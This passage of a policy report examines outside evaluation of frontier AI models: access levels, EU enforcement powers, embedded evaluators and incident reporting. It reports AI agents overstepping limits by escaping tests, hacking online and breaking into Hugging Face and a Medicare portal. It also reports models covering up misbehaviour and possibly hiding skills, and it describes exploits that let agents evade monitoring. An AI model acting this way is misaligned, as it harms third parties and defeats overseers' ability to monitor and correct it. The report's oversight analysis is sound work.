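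METR's conclusion of low risk also relied on statements from OpenAI. The company said, for example, that it had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR did not verify these statements. An outsider with only black-box access and written answers couldn't have verified most of them.

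OpenAI also had its usual right to review the report and to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to mistake the exercise for formal oversight. METR repeats this warning in its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it had better access.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each adding to the one before. They connect these levels to the European Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without precisely defining the term.

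| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, versions from during training, versions without safeguards, visible reasoning, filters that evaluators can switch off | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, filter responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning toward a goal the evaluator sets, direct access to filters |
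| Information | Training topics, instructions and tools given to the model, safeguards, statements about internal tests | How the model connects to tools and data, detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Small updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or launches that depend on the result |

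Charnock and colleagues regard level 1 as the minimum under the Code, so a developer that gives evaluators a week falls short of it. They call level 2 the current state of the art, because developers have sometimes offered fine-tuning, token probabilities and some control over token selection. They think developers could clearly provide it today, because it is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing safeguards could probably deal with any that remain. These proposals are reasonable, but they admit that the Code is open to interpretation, and a regulator could draw the lines elsewhere. They also based the levels on public information, so private arrangements may already go further.

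### How the EU's access powers work

The EU has gone further than the Code by writing evaluators' access into law. The access rules are on the European Commission's *Article 92* page and in the regulation the Commission adopted in July 2026 to carry out compulsory evaluations. Such an evaluation might follow, for example, a warning from the AI Act's scientific panel that a new model may be able to disable power grids.

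The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards, but the provider can't insist on one.

To test the model, the Commission requests access. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for failing to provide access. Article 92 refers to access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission would learn little about the model's skills relating to the power grid from source code alone, because a model's skills are in its weights.

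Article 2 of the regulation requires the European Commission to specify in its decision which tools and components it wants and on what conditions. The Commission may also set a minimum speed and volume of requests, so that a provider can't claim to comply while offering an interface too slow to use.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include the weights, the source code, internal access, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. Access to the hosting infrastructure could let the Commission check whether it was testing the same system that customers use. The Commission would hardly need the weights to learn whether the public model refuses certain requests, but it would have a much stronger case for demanding them if it were investigating whether a model that did badly on power-grid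 tasks was hiding a skill.

The list includes, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees". Employee access is a useful benchmark because the Commission doesn't have to know in advance what tools the developer has built. It should also cover a version without safeguards if some staff can use one. But Article 2 doesn't mention such versions, although Uuk had asked for them. It also doesn't say whether the Commission could order a developer to create one if none existed, and it doesn't mention interviews with staff.

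The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede" the evaluation. A limit of ten requests an hour would surely violate this requirement. It is less clear whether a week's delay in supplying documentation would, and a provider could argue that a small obstacle was not material.

The final text keeps the draft's power to have logging turned off, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that keeps copies of the test questions could train later models on them, even by accident. In METR's 2025 evaluation, the versions with visible reasoning came without "zero data retention", an arrangement under which a developer stores nothing the evaluator sends.

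The provider must then supply the access without undue delay and by the deadline. The law firm CMS advised providers to prepare early because the draft powers were so broad (*European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). Uuk welcomed this breadth, partly because a clear list makes long legal battles over access less likely.

### What access can cost

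The most serious risk would be theft of a model's weights. A thief could run the model without its filters, train away its refusals and pass copies on, and the developer could not recall them.

This risk remains even if a developer withholds the weights file, because researchers have worked out some details of a model's size and design from token probabilities alone. Casper and colleagues explain that some products of weights and activations might let somebody reconstruct the weights, while a small subset of the weights would probably be safe to share. The developer therefore has to examine what each request would reveal.

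Evaluators can also leak trade secrets without stealing anything. Someone who tests two competitors' models may learn a training technique at one company and mention it at the other. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because developers regularly hire each other's employees. But each evaluator adds to the risk that employees already pose.

An evaluator's findings can be dangerous, because a complete report on how to get past a model's filters would also guide criminals. Evaluators may also be easier to steal from than developers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. Such a key gives a thief little more than free use of models that anyone can buy, but a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be far more valuable.

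Providing access also takes staff time. The developer has to set up accounts, build secure interfaces, answer questions and review documents, often in the busy weeks before a launch. The few people who know enough to do this may be the ones fixing the model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and adopting common standards so that companies don't have to renegotiate every detail. This should reduce the work, though it would still be a greater burden for a small developer than a large one.

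### What each remedy gives up

A developer can have evaluators work on its premises and machines, so that the weights never leave the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs over 300 nuclear inspectors who work on site. On-site evaluators can use the weights directly and ask staff for help. But they may not be able to use their own tools, and specialists who can't travel can't take part. The developer may also be able to see what the evaluators are testing.

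A secure remote environment lets evaluators run calculations on the weights without copying them. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which evaluators first get complete access to a mock version of the model, write their tests on it, and then submit the tests to run on the real model. This protects the weights, but evaluators lose some freedom to explore, since an interesting result may require a new test and another submission. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem.

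Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that shield data even from the machine's operator, could also hide the tests from the developer. Charnock and colleagues say such tools need to handle large calculations more efficiently and become less cumbersome before anyone can rely on them widely.

Confidentiality duties are cheaper and quicker to arrange. They discourage leaks and make it possible to punish leakers, but they can't undo a leak. Under Article 3 of the regulation, the Commission must check an outside expert's security arrangements before appointing the expert, who must then maintain them and keep sensitive information confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an auditing team read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict agreement. The rest of the team must then trust colleagues whose evidence they can't check. Brundage and colleagues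 also suggest having AI systems summarize material that is too sensitive to share, but auditors would then depend on the summary being complete.

Secrecy also leaves the public with less to judge. An evaluator can help by publishing a redacted report and saying whether the missing parts matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but METR's reputation would suffer if the statement proved false.

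Security measures can also conflict with the evaluation. Recording everything evaluators do helps a developer detect theft, but it also lets the developer see what they tested. The European rule on logging leaves room for a compromise. For example, a developer might record how much data leaves its system without recording the evaluators' questions.

### Example: could a model help a novice make a pathogen?

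Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model would help someone without scientific training make a dangerous pathogen. The regulator can decide what access an evaluator needs by breaking that question into smaller ones.

Evaluators first need to know how much help the model could give if it tried. The public version would probably refuse, so they need the helpful-only version with the filters off. They could recruit 100 novices for a harmless laboratory task that requires similar general skills, and give half of them the model and the other half only the internet. Suppose 20 of the 50 with the model succeed, and 8 of the 50 without it. The success rates are 40% and 16%, a difference of 24 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

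√(0.40 × 0.60/50 + 0.16 × 0.84/50) ≈ 0.087,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 41 points. The model probably helps, but the evaluators don't know by how much. A larger trial would narrow the range, but recruiting more novices and supervising them could easily take longer than 20 business days.

With a result like this, the evaluators have little need for the weights, because they have already found that the model helps. If the novices with the model had done no better, the evaluators would need to check that the model hadn't performed below its ability, which they could do by reading its reasoning and fine-tuning it on harmless biology tasks. White-box access would be justified mainly if the launch depended on a negative result that the evaluators still doubted.

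The regulator must also find out whether a novice could get this help from the version on sale. To test this, evaluators need the complete product with its filters on, time to try to bypass them, and information about how they work. If the developer plans to let customers download the weights, the filters offer little protection, and it becomes essential that evaluators can fine-tune the model. Documents could show whether the developer removed dangerous biology from the training data and, based on its own checks, roughly how much remained.

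A regulator could therefore start with access close to Charnock and colleagues' level 1, with extra time for the trial. It would also need the fine-tuning access in level 2 if the model's weights were downloadable or if the regulator doubted a negative result. A small team with security clearance could keep any hazardous transcripts on a protected system and publish the size of the effect without the model's answers.

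## Monitoring over time and evaluators placed inside companies

Suppose evaluators finish the pathogen trial in May and find that the model gives novices little help. In July the developer trains the model further on scientific papers, and in September connects it to software that plans laboratory experiments. The May result may no longer be true of the product customers are using, and nobody will know without testing it again.

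### What a test before release misses

A developer's own staff often use a model long before customers do. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed within a week in July 2026, both involving versions unavailable to the public. One was the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way online and posted them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares such cases to a new airplane that crashes on bystanders during a test flight.

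Other harm would be harder to notice. Developers now use models to write much of the code for later models, and a model doing that work could falsify an experiment or steer researchers toward a dead end. A human insider could also misuse a model version that lacks safeguards. In January 2025, a post listed in METR's *Updates* argued that testing before release was inadequate for managing AI risks.

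### Repeat tests and usage monitoring

The simplest remedy is to examine the developer again. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times since October 2025. In May, METR (2026) decided that the February report's section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. In November, METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's August report. A reviewer who returns can check whether the company has dealt with earlier criticism.

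Repeat tests show only how a model behaves in tests, while usage monitoring covers real use. A program scans conversations or an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones for people to check.

Monitoring for serious misuse is hard because such misuse is rare. If customers have a million conversations with a model in a day, perhaps 100 involve serious misuse. A monitor that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent conversations would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct. The developer could make the monitor less sensitive to save its reviewers' time, but then it would miss more misuse. An attacker can also spread a task over several accounts so that no single conversation looks suspicious.

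The developer is usually the only party that can monitor use, because the conversations are its customers' private data. If customers download the weights and run the model themselves, the developer can't monitor use either. A law could require developers to report how many cases of misuse they find, but a low number might come from little misuse or from a poor monitor. Outsiders therefore need to test the monitor too, for example by trying to get forbidden actions past it. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should protect their tools for observing AI systems as carefully as critical security infrastructure, because the systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

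### Incident reports and their deadlines

Governments learn from incident reports about failures that somebody has already noticed. Reporting deadlines vary widely, and they are shorter for American banks and nuclear plants than for most AI developers.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
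| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Proposal by California's expert panel | 48 hours |
| US banks, for serious computer-security incidents | 36 hours |
| US nuclear plants | 1, 4 or 8 hours, depending on the event |

The panel that advised Governor Newsom in November proposed cutting California's general reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reported. A developer will rarely understand an incident within two days, so its first report would contain a lot of guesswork. The European Code handles this by asking for a short initial report, then regular updates and a final report. With a similar arrangement, 48 hours seems manageable, and the faster report could matter a great deal to other companies that the same agents might be attacking.

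A shorter deadline would not reduce the time before discovery. If an agent breaks into a company on June 1 and its developer notices on June 10, the report is due on June 25 under the present rule and on June 12 under the proposed one. If the developer doesn't notice until August, neither rule requires a report before then. Poor monitoring therefore means a developer has fewer incidents to report and later deadlines for the rest.

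California's definition of "critical safety incidents" includes a model's escape from control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. An agent that broke into a stranger's computers but injured nobody might not qualify. The panel also recommends expanding incident reporting, which could bring in more information than the faster deadline.

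METR proposes investigating reported behavior by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site, then returned twice for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators already working inside the company would at least have known where to look.

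### What embedded evaluation is

In embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside a developer for months or longer. On November 27, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office defined it as giving qualified, independent external evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation so that they can assess systemic risks over an extended period. The definition comes from an invitation to a January 2027 workshop and has no legal force.

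The idea became prominent in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress in AI capabilities should slow to give safety work time to keep up. As a first step, he proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei also thought that companies would agree on common standards more easily if evaluators could confirm that everyone was following them.

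Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the proposal and promised that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Both promises are voluntary, and none of the laws in force requires a developer to host evaluators permanently. The European Commission can demand employee-level access under Article 92, but only for a particular evaluation.

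### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also says that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

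The agreement with METR came a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can read this material and tell the public what they conclude. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

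Anthropic is developing three tiers of external evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still redact their reports. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier.

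OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. It says they will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
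- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.
- Transluce will carry out its six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of these assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the evaluators' first task in Amodei's proposal.

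The terms differ most on staff and publication. Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint would have to be on the approved list or willing to let the company know. None of the assessors has access to Slack, which OpenAI's employees use to message each other.

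OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list, that no standards exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Three former safety employees, whom OpenAI had fired, see the program as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. The three may have personal reasons to criticize the company, but on the published terms they are right that assessors don't get employee-like access. The program may still satisfy OpenAI's much less demanding promise under the White House accord.

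### Proposed conditions

The AI Office points workshop applicants to three earlier texts: a white paper from the research organization GovAI, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, and a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum setting out minimum conditions. Tom's Guide reports on an open letter, presumably the same letter, in which a group of evaluators says that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would have trouble meeting that condition because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

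METR published its own proposals the day before Anthropic announced their agreement. METR asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones notes that METR had also said evaluators investigating unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (pilot) |
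|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | Two people |
| Duration | Continuing, under Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Three weeks |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Internal code and documents; some technical staff |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty | Devices had to stay on the premises |
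| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports | A broad summary |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR may publicly dispute them | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable; Apollo may explain the effect | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose it |

The right to dispute a redaction is valuable because it lets evaluators alert readers to missing evidence. If METR concluded that a monitoring system was weak and Anthropic removed the evidence, METR could still say that something was missing and that it disagreed with the removal. In OpenAI's pilot, the evaluators could not have told readers this.

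Under an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that managers ignored a warning, and OpenAI won't confirm this, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also makes it hardest to publish the most embarrassing claims that only employees know about.

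The AI Office goes further than any of these agreements in the questions for its workshop. It asks who should settle a dispute if evaluators find they need a wider scope, how long a provider may delay publication, and whether reports should indicate if redacted material affects the conclusions. The current agreements generally require the company's consent for a wider scope.

### What embedded evaluators have found so far

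Most of the public findings concern monitoring systems. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that their two researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with the full permissions of the person using them. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and published only a broad summary.

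OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. They assessed the system as it was on or before July 21, while OpenAI was still expanding it.

Two researchers found serious problems in three weeks, which suggests that this kind of access is useful. Their work doesn't show that permanent access is better than regular visits, because they were there only for a limited time. METR's continuing access to Anthropic and the four assessments at OpenAI started too recently to settle the question.

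### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

Other industries have had permanent inspectors for decades. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work full time inside the largest banks.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s and usually has at least two at each site. They can walk into the control room, watch repairs and attend meetings without arranging a visit. Because every plant has resident inspectors, researchers can't easily compare plants with and without them. Inspectors on site can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. The commission's own review found that it had missed signs of the problem for years, even though it had inspectors at the plant.

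Examiners placed inside banks can also miss problems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when one trading unit lost around $6 billion. Senate investigators found that the bank had left important data about the unit out of its reports and that the regulator hadn't noticed.

There is better evidence that supervision in general reduces risk. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with banks of the same size in other districts that do not. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans, and their profits and growth were no lower. The study did not measure whether examiners worked on site at the banks.

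The evidence on whether evaluators grow sympathetic to the companies they monitor is less encouraging. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. Staff he interviewed described a culture of deference to banks, and one claimed to have seen it affect examiners within three weeks. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories in global supply chains and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. This pattern is consistent with auditors growing more lenient with people they knew, though some of the factories may have improved.

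Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered the banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Because both groups examined the same banks, much of the difference must come from the supervisors. A bank examined only by state supervisors would therefore have looked safer than it did to federal supervisors.

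### The case against embedding

Embedded AI evaluators have the same reasons as bank examiners to sympathize with the companies they examine. At present they also depend on the developer to invite them back, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

Evaluators placed inside a company may also start advising it. An evaluator who finds a weak monitor will naturally suggest a better one, and a year later may have to judge a system that is partly their own work. Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI already comes close to consulting, since the main audience for the work is OpenAI's researchers. The advice may make models safer, but someone else should do the later assessment.

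Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. His firm sells security services, but the comparison with JPMorgan's 65 examiners supports him, and those examiners still missed a $6 billion loss. A small team can do good work on a narrow question, but the public may hear about evaluators inside the company and assume they are watching everything.

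Developers worry that evaluators will see too much. The risk of leaks is a legitimate reason to restrict access, but developers can also use it as an excuse for restrictions they want for other reasons.

Rotation is the usual safeguard against evaluators becoming sympathetic to the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has normally limited inspectors to seven years at one plant. AI changes faster and the teams are smaller, so a shorter limit would make sense. If two members of a six-person team left each year, nobody would stay longer than three years, and at least four people would always know the company. But the departing evaluators would have to be replaced, and if the two who leave Anthropic move to the team at OpenAI, they take their knowledge of Anthropic's secrets with them.

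A second safeguard, a cooling-off period, would deter AI evaluators from using a placement to win a job at the company they evaluate. Senior American bank examiners who have spent enough time on one bank may not work for it during the year after they leave their agency. The AI Office has asked workshop participants about both safeguards.

Neither helps much if the people who remain share an interest in keeping the relationship friendly. A regulator could therefore have a second group, which never works at the company, reread a sample of the embedded team's evidence and reach its own conclusions, much as federal examiners took turns with state ones. The second group would also need access to the confidential material, so the developer would have to trust more outsiders.

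## How a duty to be evaluated is enforced

A developer that doesn't want outsiders reading its confidential material may refuse them access, delay it, or hand over only part of what they ask for. The consequences it risks depend on where it sells its models. The EU has the most detailed enforcement procedure, which the European Commission began using in August 2026.

### From a question to a fine in the EU

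The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice. It may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

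The mildest formal power is a request for information. When the European Commission makes one under Article 91, it must give the same kinds of details as in a request for access to a model, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the developer remains responsible for what they say.

The next step is an evaluation under Article 92, although the AI Office can go straight to it when investigating a systemic risk.

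The European Commission's *Article 93* covers what the Commission may demand next. The Commission can tell a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, so a developer could delay this demand by obstructing the evaluation. But the Commission can also restrict sales of the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled, without an evaluation first, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate. The article calls all these demands "requests", but a developer that ignores one can face a fine.

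Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and legal representatives, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which requires developers to test their models. On a literal reading, the Commission can fine a developer for never testing a model but can't use Article 93 to make it run the tests.

A developer can also offer to reduce a risk, for example by keeping a filter for dangerous biology questions switched on. The Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

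In urgent cases, a regulation the Commission adopted in July 2026 lets it impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must have evidence that at first sight shows a breach. The Act's articles on the Commission's powers over general-purpose models don't mention interim measures, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission has given itself a power the Act doesn't contain. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict a model's sale.

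The last step is a fine, which the European Commission's *Article 101* caps at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, failed to answer a request properly, ignored a measure, or withheld access for an evaluation.

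Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer receives the documents that the findings cite, with confidential passages removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file if they agree not to share it with their client. The developer can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

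The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The Commission has no deadline for finishing an investigation.

It is unclear whether the Commission can also impose periodic penalties, which grow each day that a developer refuses to comply. Article 101 lets it impose "fines", then explains how to set the amount of "the fine or periodic penalty payment". The July regulation mentions periodic payments only in its rules on time limits. Neither text specifies when the Commission may impose them or how large they may be. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, expressly allows periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. A court could easily decide that a passing reference in the AI Act does not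 create a similar power. Without that power, a developer might pay a fine and keep refusing access, and the Commission would have to start another case or restrict the model.

### The first requests

The AI Office's first requests for information date from August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq, which republishes legal commentary, gives August 29, which can't be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on August 26, after an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner.

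The August requests were binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91 of the Act, which governs requests about general-purpose models, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 lists failure to comply as a ground for a fine. For certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, Mondaq explains, the Act distinguishes between a simple request, which a company needn't answer, and a formal decision, but Article 91 makes no such distinction. Euractiv reports that a developer that doesn't answer would get a second request before it risked a fine.

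A Commission spokesman told MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among them.

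The Commission sent the safety questions to the developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. If developers follow it, it could affect how much access evaluators get long before the Commission itself demands access.

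On November 6, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped from their tests. According to ECO, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Developers already have to report serious incidents, and both companies had done so, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

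The Commission says it has only asked for information and is assessing the answers, although several news outlets have called these requests an investigation. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that formal proceedings against the two companies could start in December or slip to January.

The Commission may not have enough people for many such cases. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The Office can get some outside help through the channels it has opened for whistleblowers and for complaints by businesses that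 build products on a developer's model. Those businesses may notice problems that officials would miss.

### Does the Act reach a model still under test?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and one of the models behind them was not yet on sale. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

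A Commission official gave a different view in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The official's reading depends on the effects of the escape, not on the exclusion's exception for "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to break into other companies. A court might accept the official's reading, since otherwise a developer could avoid the Act by never finishing its tests. Or it might decide that a developer doesn't put a model on the market by losing control of it.

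The Commission has a safer argument if the developer later sells the model in the EU. It could then ask whether the developer had properly assessed the risks while building it. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission couldn't demand access to an unreleased model that its developer had never offered in Europe, even if the developer's own staff had been using it for months.

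### Penalties and powers elsewhere

American state laws rely on civil penalties, and the amounts are small for a company with billions in revenue. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, her office said the maximum penalty was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois can seek a civil penalty from a developer that skips its yearly audit, but it can't stop a developer from selling its model because of a bad audit report.

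States can also use their general laws after something has gone wrong. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

The panel that advised Governor Newsom proposed a much stronger power. State officials could order the immediate shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous if its developer refuses to contain it, CalMatters reported. The panel would also require developers to show they can shut down their models in an emergency. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

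The proposal includes judicial review of a shutdown order, and the effect of that review will depend heavily on its timing. If a judge must approve the order first, agents could go on attacking hospitals or banks during the hearing. If the order takes effect at once, a mistaken official could cut off millions of customers before a judge has seen the evidence. In similar emergencies, courts already let an order take effect for a few days and then require officials to justify it, which would probably work here.

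Australia's planned regulator could penalize companies for refusing independent evaluation and for failing to tell the government "rapidly" about cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal in June. The review of that incident recommended considering criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of the rules. It also suggested a new offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The government plans to introduce its standards in parliament in 2027.

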